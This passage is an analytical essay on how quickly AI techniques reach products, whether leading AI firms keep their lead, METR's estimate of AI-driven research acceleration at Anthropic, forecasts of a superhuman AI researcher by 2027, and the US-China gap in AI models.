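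This decline doesn't show that innovation in general has sped up, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The imitation lag is measured from when the first product goes on sale, so a technique could spend 40 years in the laboratory and still have a short lag. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the decline to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and some of it to larger markets. Easier movement of knowledge might also have helped firms use academic research sooner, but Agarwal and Gort's data can't show whether it did. For AI, the imitation lag matters most to whether a leading firm can keep its lead.

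### The lag for AI techniques

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. In October 2018 the company published BERT, a language model built on the transformer, and a year later it began using BERT in its search engine. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* calls ChatGPT the first commercially successful project based on the transformer, though Google was already making money from BERT through its search engine.

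Learning from human feedback began at almost the same time. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play video games and control simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. OpenAI announced in January 2022 that language models trained with human feedback had become the default in its paid service.

In January 2022, Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers by showing it examples worked out step by step. OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons step by step without such examples, two years and eight months later, in September 2024.

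Three techniques reached products in 2025. Text diffusion drafts a whole passage and refines it in several steps, instead of writing one token after another. Researchers demonstrated it in early 2021, and the American start-up Inception introduced a commercial model, Mercury Coder, in February 2025. In October 2024, the researcher Keller Jordan demonstrated Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version to train Kimi K2, released in July 2025. In February 2025, DeepSeek, another Chinese company, published a form of sparse attention, in which the model uses only selected parts of a long text. It released a model with a related design that September.

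| Technique | First published | Product | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | Google Search, October 2019 | 2.4 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5.5 |
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | OpenAI's default models, January 2022 | 4.6 |
| BERT | October 2018 | Google Search, October 2019 | 1.0 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 2.6 |
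| Text diffusion | February 2021 | Mercury Coder, February 2025 | 4.0 |
| Muon | October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 0.6 |

For techniques that improve an existing product, the lag has fallen from about 12 months to between seven and nine, based on three cases. The earlier case is BERT, which improved an existing search engine. The later two, Muon and sparse attention, improved a kind of model that companies already sold. Customers didn't need to learn anything new, and the developer only had to put the improvement into its next model. The apparent fall from about five years to less than one therefore overstates how much the lag has shortened.

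Techniques that led to a new kind of model or product took longer. The lag was 5.5 years for ChatGPT, 4.6 for human feedback, 2.6 for reasoning and 4.0 for text diffusion. It seems to have fallen somewhat, but not steadily.

Several of the dates are also debatable. OpenAI later explained that the models it sold in early 2022 had learned from human ratings by a simpler method, without reinforcement learning. The full method reached customers only in November 2022, which raises the lag from 4.6 to 5.5 years. The lag for chain-of-thought prompting could instead be cut to almost zero, because anyone with access to a good enough model could use the prompting method on the day the paper appeared. The 2.6 years measure how long it took to build a product around the idea.

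Sparse attention is also older than the table suggests. OpenAI published a version in 2019, and counting from then would make the lag more than six years. But Moonshot AI was already using a similar method to serve customers before it published that method, two days after DeepSeek's paper.

Companies increasingly keep their methods secret until they release a product, or longer. OpenAI, for example, has never published the full training method for o1. If a company works on a technique for two years and first describes it on release day, the lag from publication to release is zero. Secrecy can therefore make the lag appear to shrink even if development takes as long as before.

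### Slow cases and failures

The table includes only techniques that reached the market. In October 2017, four months after the transformer, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google published capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images. They attracted a lot of attention but haven't become the basis of any major product, so, like X-ray lithography, they have no lag to record. We can use an average of the recorded lags to estimate how long a technique takes if it succeeds, but not how long a field will wait for a successful technique.

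Recent techniques also look faster because the slow ones haven't reached the market yet. Suppose half of each year's new techniques take one year to get there and half take five. By late 2026, all the techniques from 2017 have arrived, with an average lag of three years. Only the fast half of those from early 2025 have arrived, so their average is one year. The lag seems to have fallen by two-thirds, although the true average is still three years.

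Grouping techniques by the year of the product avoids this problem, and text diffusion then counts as a 2025 case with a lag of four years. But this approach is biased towards short lags when research is growing. If half of each year's new techniques take one year to reach the market and half take five, and the number of new techniques doubles every two years, then four times as many fast techniques as slow ones reach the market this year. Their average lag is (4 × 1 + 1 × 5)/5 = 1.8 years, even though the average for techniques invented in any one year is still three.

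A better test would list every technique that attracted attention in a given year, including the failures, and count how many were in products two years later. Using the same two-year cut-off for every year avoids having to wait for slow techniques to reach the market.

### How much of the transformer's lag was scaling up?

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that this delay won't recur now that laboratories have so much computing power.

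Training compute figures support the first part of this argument. The larger model in the 2017 transformer paper took about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. GPT-3, whose improved successors powered ChatGPT, took about 3 × 10²³ in 2020, roughly 15,000 times as much. If one of today's training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP takes three months, the same chips could do the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in about seven hours.

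But some of those years went into learning what to scale. Researchers had to find out how model size and the amount of text should grow together, write software to spread training across thousands of chips, and discover that a large enough model could do tasks it hadn't been specifically trained to do. They would have to redo much of this work for a different kind of model, which might also run poorly on today's chips because designers have spent years improving them for transformers. Text diffusion still took four years to reach the market, even though enough computing power for a small commercial model was available throughout.

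Other techniques were delayed by the lack of a strong base model, which in Adner and Kapoor's terms was a missing complement. Human feedback and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems both work well only if the language model can already produce a good answer some of the time. Strong base models now exist, so the next technique that needs one can start immediately. A technique that needs a complement nobody has built, such as a reliable way to grade business plans, may still take as long as earlier techniques did.

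### From a finished model to its release

A developer may not release a model as soon as it is ready. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for nine months because it feared misuse. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, then spent about seven months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. It showed results from o3 in December 2024 and released a somewhat different version four months later. These delays get shorter, but three models from one company aren't enough to show a trend, and the reasons for the delays differed.

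More frequent releases don't show how long a technique takes to reach the market either. The newsletter One Useful Thing observed in 2026 that the leading American laboratories were releasing better models faster than ever. A company could release models more often while holding each one back for six months, if it started new ones often enough. The newsletter also noted that government interventions had temporarily stopped access to two of the most powerful models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, so the delay no longer always ends at release.

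A constant release delay would shift the public record of progress later without changing its slope, but a growing delay would make progress look slower than it is. Suppose that the time horizon of a laboratory's best model doubles every four months, and that over one year the release delay grows from one month to five. The time horizon grows eightfold in the laboratory that year. The public sees only eight months of that progress, a fourfold increase, and would calculate a doubling time of six months. If safety testing takes longer as models become more dangerous, charts of public models could bend while the technology is still improving at the old rate. Pauses in training, by contrast, slow progress in the laboratory as well.

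### From release to ordinary use

The spread of AI through firms is slower and easier to measure. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of firms that reported using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. The Bureau has since changed the question, so later figures aren't comparable. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026.

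At that rate, half of firms would be using AI in about 4.7 years if the share rises in a straight line, or about 3.4 years if it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Both estimates are rough, because they rest on a change of only four percentage points. They also count a firm as a user even if it uses AI very little.

Large companies are moving faster by some measures. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit, the last of the possible end points, was flat at 37%. Profit may follow once firms have reorganized their work, but the survey can't show whether it will.

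One Useful Thing attributes slow adoption to how slowly people and committees make decisions. A company that wrote its AI plan before the winter of 2025 planned for systems that could do a couple of hours of work with many errors. A few months later, a single request could produce 16 hours of work or more. The newsletter contrasts this with OpenAI, where a quarter of employees run at least four agents at once every week, and where legal and personnel staff have adopted agents almost as quickly as programmers. OpenAI's staff have unusually good access to the technology and to people who understand it, so their adoption is probably close to the fastest possible.

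Laboratories can invent new techniques while firms are still adopting the old ones, but slow adoption can leave them unable to pay for the work. If firms take five years to get value from each generation of models, investors have to finance several generations before they know whether the first one paid off.

### Which stages are shorter?

The clearest decline is in the time before rivals enter a market, which fell nearly tenfold in less than a century. Mansfield's surveys suggest that the time from academic research to a first product fell less, and only from the late 1980s. In AI, scaling up is probably the stage that has shortened most, since a laboratory can now repeat a frontier training run from 2020 in hours. This helps most with improvements to existing models, which now reach customers in well under a year.

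In the most recent cases, techniques that require a new kind of model have still taken roughly two and a half to four years to reach the market. If that continues, whatever replaces today's methods in 2029 has probably already worked in a laboratory, though secrecy may keep outsiders from finding it.

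## Can the leading firms keep their place from one curve to the next?

An industry can reach its next S-curve on time even if its leading firm doesn't. Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) totals each supplier's sales of lithography machines up to 1986 and finds a different leader in every generation.

| Generation of machine | Leading supplier | Share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt | 44% |
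| Proximity | Canon | 67% |
| Projection | Perkin-Elmer | 78% |
| First steppers | GCA | 55% |
| Later steppers | Nikon | 70% |

Chipmakers kept printing finer lines even as the leading machine maker changed, because they could buy from whichever company had the best machine. Henderson and Clark think the leading machine makers kept losing their place because each generation changed how the machine's parts fitted together, while the old leader's engineers went on solving the problems of the previous design.

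AI progress likewise only requires some firm to move to the next technique in time. But the leading firms pay for much of the research, so it matters whether they have good reason to make their own products obsolete. Economists have disagreed about this since the 1960s.

### What does a leader gain by replacing its own product?

Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product replaces profits that the monopolist already earns. Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied that the monopolist also has more to lose if a rival gets there first. Both arguments work with the same invented profits, in millions of dollars:

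| Who develops the new technology | Monopolist's profit | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 0 |
| The monopolist | 100 | 0 |
| The newcomer | 20 | 50 |

If the monopolist expects no rival, it gains 40 by developing the technology, while a newcomer would gain 50. If the research costs 45, only the newcomer would pay for it. But if the monopolist knows that a newcomer will succeed unless it acts first, it earns 100 by developing the technology and 20 by not doing so. The technology is then worth 80 to the monopolist and only 50 to the newcomer, so the monopolist outbids the newcomer. This happens whenever a monopoly earns more than two competitors earn together (here 100 against 70), which is normal because competitors undercut each other.

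Real firms are usually somewhere in between. If the monopolist thinks a newcomer will succeed with probability q, its gain from acting is

100 − [20q + 60(1 − q)] = 40 + 40q

This exceeds the newcomer's 50 when q is above 1/4. A leader that thinks the next technology is far-fetched will therefore invest too little to keep its place, even if it calculates correctly.

Gilbert and Newbery also assume that the winner gets a patent, which shuts the loser out. AI firms can rarely shut rivals out this way. If both firms end up with the new technology and earn 40 each, doing the research raises the monopolist's profit only from 20 to 40, and that gain of 20 doesn't cover a research cost of 45. Quick imitation weakens the best reason for expecting leaders to stay ahead.

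### Competition between equals

Several AI developers are close to the front, so a model with one monopolist doesn't fit them well. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, modelled industries in which two firms are either level or one step apart. Suppose a firm that is one step ahead earns 50 and the firm behind it earns nothing:

| | Mild competition | Fierce competition |
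|---|---|---|
| Each of two level firms earns | 40 | 10 |
| A level firm gains by pulling ahead | 10 | 40 |
| A follower gains by catching up | 40 | 10 |

Fierce competition pushes evenly matched firms to innovate to get ahead, but it discourages followers because catching up earns them so little. Evenly matched firms have little reason to innovate when competition is mild, so in most industries they stay evenly matched, and a bit more competition increases innovation. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead. Most industries then consist of a leader and a discouraged follower, so still more competition reduces innovation. Innovation therefore follows an inverted U as competition increases.

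Aghion and colleagues found this inverted U in the patents of about 300 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Hashmi's 2013 study of American manufacturers instead found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, so the inverted U is not a general law.

A rival can slow the leader down slightly, as AMD did to Intel in computer processors. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) modeled the two firms' prices and research spending and customers' decisions to upgrade, fitted the model to industry data, and then simulated the market without AMD. In the simulation, processors improved 4.2% faster, but higher prices cost consumers $12 billion a year. Processors last for years, so even a monopolist has to compete with the chips it has already sold.

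This reason applies much less to AI. Customers mostly rent models by the month or the token, so they own nothing that competes with the next model, and a monopolist would have less reason to hurry. But the leading developers are nearly level, which in Aghion and colleagues' economic model gives them a strong incentive to reach the next technique first. Firms a long way behind have a weaker incentive in that model.

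### Firms that missed the next technology

Richard Foster told managers to switch technologies before the old one levelled off, and he had many examples of firms that didn't. In *Innovation* (1986) he listed the ten leading makers of vacuum tubes in 1955. Four of them were also among the ten leading makers of transistors that year. By 1975 only one of them, RCA, was among the ten leading makers of integrated circuits.

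Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) attributes such failures to what firms' existing customers want. Makers of hard disk drives were good at improving the drives they already sold, but often missed the move to a smaller size. In 1981 a typical 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 per megabyte, while an 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes at $50 per megabyte. The 8-inch firms' customers built minicomputers and had no use for the smaller drive. Newcomers sold it to makers of desktop computers, then improved it until minicomputer makers wanted it too. Of the four leading 8-inch firms, only Micropolis became a significant maker of 5.25-inch drives.

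In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh (2015) asked experts about 77 of the cases that Christensen and his co-author had cited, and found that only seven matched all four main parts of the theory.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used the same industry to compare Arrow's effect with Gilbert and Newbery's. He followed drive makers between 1981 and 1998 as they moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, which newcomers adopted sooner than insiders. He estimated the costs at which each firm's actual decisions would have been profitable, then simulated the industry with one motive removed at a time. Insiders had lower innovation costs than newcomers and a strong motive to keep them out, but they still hesitated. Their fear that new drives would take sales from their old ones explained at least 57% of the gap in adoption between the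 two groups.

This is better evidence than a list of failures because Igami also models the firms that adopted early and the opposing motives. But it covers only one industry and depends on the model's assumptions. The turnover did buyers little harm, since storage kept getting exponentially cheaper for decades while many of the original drive makers disappeared.

### Seven weeks at the top

The typical leading model on the ECI kept its place for only about seven weeks. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026 and has kept changing since. Not all 17 changes brought in a different firm, because a company can overtake its own earlier model. If three equally good firms set records in random order, the leading firm would set the next record a third of the time, so about 11 of the 17 changes would bring in a different firm.

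The group of leading firms is much more stable than the order within it. All four record-setting models in the earlier table of ECI scores, from June 2024 to September 2026, came from OpenAI or Anthropic. In that period OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic released its own five months later. Both firms therefore stayed in the leading group through at least one move to a new technique.

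Christensen's theory suggests that established firms usually handle a new technique well when it immediately improves what their existing customers care about. Reasoning models were slower and cost more per answer, but they were immediately better at the programming and mathematics those customers valued. A technique that starts out worse for existing customers would be more dangerous to the leading firms. Text diffusion may be one, since it offered speed before top capability, and a start-up was the first to sell it.

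Google came closest to losing its place as the disk-drive makers did. It had invented the transformer, and in 2021 it announced a chatbot, LaMDA, but OpenAI's ChatGPT reached the public first. Arrow's effect may be part of the reason, because a chatbot that answers questions competes with the search pages where Google sells advertisements. Google also worried about wrong answers. Unlike most of the 8-inch drive makers, though, it caught up, because it still had the researchers, data centres and money.

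Commercial positions can change quickly too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic would catch up in about a year if it started with a third of OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, so newcomers can join the leading group, though doing so takes a great deal of money.

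### What insiders have, and how it gets out

Part of that money now pays for AI models that do research. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A start-up with 100 researchers would pay about $88 million a year for the same usage. OpenAI pays less because it runs its own models.

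Staff at the leading firms can also use models that nobody else has. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and staff who used the best one estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. In a small poll at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. In a separate survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Nobody had to make these trades, so the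 answers are better evidence of staff's enthusiasm for the models than of the models' value.

This advantage lasts only until the company releases the model and rivals can rent it. If the time horizon doubles every four months and the company uses a model internally for four months before release, insiders work with tools about one doubling ahead of everyone else's.

The advantage from unpublished results may last longer. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had cut details from METR's report because they were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Anthropic evidently believes its rivals don't already know all of these details.

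But employees who leave a firm take its secrets with them. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and all eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper eventually left Google, several of them to start companies. Rivals can also learn from a product without seeing how its maker built it. DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and it published its method, which helped other developers.

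### Does AI research bring the next curve sooner?

AI models could change this balance if they find new techniques, because the firm with the best model would then be the most likely to invent the next technique. So far they mostly help researchers carry out ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pre-training researchers developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change.

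The difference matters because long-run growth in the multiplying chain depends on the gain per technique and the spacing, but not on the rise time. If agents help engineers climb each curve faster but people still find new techniques at the old rate, progress speeds up for a while and then returns to its earlier pace.

Suppose researchers find a new technique every two years, each technique takes two years to climb its S-curve, and AI agents cut the climb to one year. The midpoint of each curve then comes half a year after the discovery instead of a full year. If the whole change happens within one year, that year brings about a year and a half of progress. Afterward, growth returns to its old rate unless discoveries also become more frequent or larger, and the field stays six months ahead of where it would have been. So a year of faster progress doesn't by itself show that discoveries are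 coming closer together.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

The most detailed evidence of faster progress is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain this.

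*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. So part of the speed-up may be Anthropic catching up with or overtaking its rivals, rather than the whole field moving faster.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. This share is harder to check than the speed-up itself, because there is no comparison case in which Anthropic did the same research without AI. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Its staff disagreed among themselves on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

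Staff estimates of their own productivity need particular caution. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted from its own research that people answer such questions inaccurately. Even taken at face value, a twelvefold gain in productivity doesn't mean twelvefold progress. If AI makes part of the work 12 times faster and overall progress 1.7 times faster, Amdahl's law suggests that roughly 55% of the work hasn't sped up at all. Even infinitely fast agents would then raise the pace only to 1.8 times the old one. If the true productivity gain is threefold, the limit is 2.6 times.

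METR saw no such limit coming soon, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Amdahl's law also assumes that the share of work that can be sped up is fixed, while agents can take over new parts of research. Still, the calculation shows that a huge gain in individual productivity can produce a much smaller gain in overall progress.

Anthropic's public account had been more cautious. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the company's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

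### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in 2025, in which AI research accelerates into superintelligence within about two years. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that real progress was five months ahead of the scenario. They put the part of Anthropic's speed-up that comes from AI at 1.7. This matches taking 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. The same calculation shows how much the answer depends on METR's uncertain total:

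| Total speed-up | Part due to AI |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (low value that would not surprise METR) | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (benchmarks with other laboratories included) | 1.3 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 1.7 |
| 3 (high value that would not surprise METR) | 2.4 |

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations, based on measures such as staff productivity and the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026.

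The February date is the weakest of these. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the matching simulations therefore selects the model's most explosive futures, which are the wrong ones if the true speed-up is 1.3. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that their model went wrong and that they couldn't establish why. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's finding surprised so many people, since six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

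The agreement between their methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from the same company over the same year. An error in those data would shift all the dates together.

### Fifteen minutes or two hours?

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that records of real research work contradict these forecasts. In a September 2026 article on Noah Smith's blog, he wrote that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the company's research tasks without help only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes or less. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long. He also noted that Anthropic's chart of its own research showed no tasks that AI had completed entirely on its own.

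In November, Naam added figures that Google had published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. For each company, he compared the length of task its models could complete at 80% reliability with the length their benchmark scores would predict. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. His figures imply actual lengths of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

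Naam's claim that progress on real work is also much slower than forecast depends heavily on the 80% standard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up study in November with the same main title, gives success rates for longer tasks in March and October. The last two rows of the table below show time horizons calculated from these rates with METR's formula, as if every task in a group had the length at the midpoint of the group's range on a logarithmic scale.

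| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmarks, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. Agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones. These estimates are rough because each month's curve passes through only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of those points. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave agents. Still, the 80% values are close to Naam's.

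Benchmarks do exaggerate what agents can do in real work. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, at least seven times the October figure for OpenAI. Success also varies a lot by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing software to run finished models. Some real tasks may also be impossible or too vaguely described for anyone to complete. If 10% of tasks are like this, an agent must succeed at 89% of the rest to reach the 80% standard, so Naam's comparison makes agents look somewhat worse than they are.

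Low reliability matters most when AI does research without people. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at each step has an 11% chance of getting through ten steps without a mistake. A researcher who checks each step can catch the failures and still save a lot of time. In the first part of 2026, over half of OpenAI's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. Naam and METR can both be right, because Naam measures how well AI works alone and METR measures how fast people work with it.

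They disagree more about the future. Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce a further gain 10% to 20% as large. An initial gain of 10 points would then grow to between 11.1 and 12.5 points and stop. If AI makes progress 1.7 times faster, as METR estimates, each further gain would be about 41% as large as the one before (1 − 1/1.7), and the loop would need to be only about 2.4 times stronger. METR's estimate considerably weakens Naam's argument, but it doesn't show that the loop will ever sustain itself.

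### Would the leader pull away?

If a firm's own models speed up its research, its lead should grow. OpenAI gains 16.4 points a year on its version of the ECI, only slightly more than Epoch AI's figure of 14 for the whole frontier. If Anthropic used to gain 14 points a year and now gains 1.9 times as many, it gains about 27. The companies' scales aren't identical, but on these figures Anthropic would gain about 10 points a year more than OpenAI, which is more than seven months of progress at OpenAI's rate.

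There was no such gap between public models in September 2026, nearly a year after the speed-up began. OpenAI's Astra was then two points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the ECI. Anthropic may have kept its best models to itself, or it may have started the year behind. METR's estimate may also be too high, or OpenAI may have sped up in ways its index doesn't capture. Future releases should help decide between these explanations. If Anthropic is pulling away, its models should soon stay in first place for many months, because a rival 10 points behind would need more than half a year to reach Anthropic's current level, and Anthropic would have improved further by then.

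## What do rivalry between countries and attempts to slow down change?

Rivalry between countries makes a chain of S-curves more likely to continue, because when one country falters, another may find the next technology. However, rivals often each pay for the same research. The lead in chip lithography moved from the United States to Japan and then to the Netherlands while chips kept improving. In AI, most estimates put China four to eight months behind the United States. Deliberate pauses in AI have so far lasted only weeks.

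Suppose each of two countries has a 50% chance of finding the next technology before the current one stalls. If they search independently, there is a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. If both back the same idea, the chance may still be only 50%, and the duplicated spending doesn't improve it. If only one country makes the discovery, progress stalls in the other unless the technology spreads there.

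### Japan's chip programme and the American response

From 1976 to 1980 the Japanese government and five companies (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) ran a joint research programme on the next generation of chips. It cost about ¥70 billion, then roughly $300 million, and the government paid about 40%. Much of the work was on electron beams, which never replaced optical lithography in mass production. But the programme also asked Nikon to build a stepper, a machine that prints one small part of a wafer at a time. The American firm GCA had begun selling steppers in 1978, and Nikon followed in 1980 and later took most of the market.

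Japanese firms' share of world DRAM sales rose to around 80% in the late 1980s, and Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985. The programme doesn't fully explain this rise, since Japanese firms also had cheap loans and made fewer defective chips.

The United States responded with a trade agreement in 1986, in which Japan promised to stop selling chips below cost and to open its market. In 1987, 14 American companies founded Sematech, a research consortium that received about $100 million a year from the federal government until 1996. American firms regained the largest share of world chip sales in 1993. It is hard to tell how much Sematech contributed to this, because Intel had moved into microprocessors and South Korea's Samsung was taking the DRAM market from Japan. Sematech failed to save GCA, which closed in 1993.

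Sematech seems to have reduced duplicated research. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that its members cut their total research spending by about $300 million, probably because they no longer all paid for the same work. Countries had no such arrangement with one another. In the 1980s the United States, Japan and West Germany each paid for research on X-ray lithography, which did not become the dominant method in any of them.

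Rivalry between countries made little difference to the users of memory chips. DRAM capacity kept quadrupling every three years while the lead passed from American to Japanese to Korean firms.

### How extreme ultraviolet reached the Netherlands

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the machines before them. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

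| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT reports the first printed image |
| 1997 | A group of chipmakers led by Intel starts paying three US national laboratories to develop the method, at a cost of about $250 million |
| 1999 | The US government lets the Dutch firm ASML join the project, but not Nikon or Canon |
| 2001 | The laboratories finish a prototype, and ASML buys Silicon Valley Group, a leading American maker of lithography machines |
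| 2006 | ASML ships its first two development machines |
| 2019 | The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses the method in mass production |

American laboratories did much of the early work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, but by the late 1990s no American machine maker was strong enough to finish it. The chain of S-curves continued because the Dutch firm ASML could finish it, though ASML needed light sources from San Diego and mirrors from the German company Zeiss.

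The process also left ASML as the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet machines. Nikon and Canon ran their own programmes, with support from the Japanese government, but never sold a production machine. If ASML stalls, no rival is ready to take over.

### How far behind is China?

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters. The leading American models are closed. Researchers therefore often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States, although Alibaba also sells closed models and OpenAI and Google have released some open ones.

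On the ECI, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In a direct comparison using data from 2023 to 2025, it found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

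For hacking alone, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months.

| Models compared | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|
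| Open-weight and closed, 2026 | General (ECI) | 4 months |
| Chinese and American, 2023–2025 | General (ECI) | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | General (CAISI) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, mid-2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, October 2026 | Hacking (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

(GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai.)

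The lag between open and closed models is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's present level. It doesn't measure how long the open model's developer will need to reach today's frontier. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI score of 151.6, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. GPT-5.4 Pro was already six points ahead of Kimi K2.6, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro was almost eight points ahead, but the lag in months hadn't changed. At Epoch AI's long-run rate of 14 points a year, gaining eight points takes about seven months.

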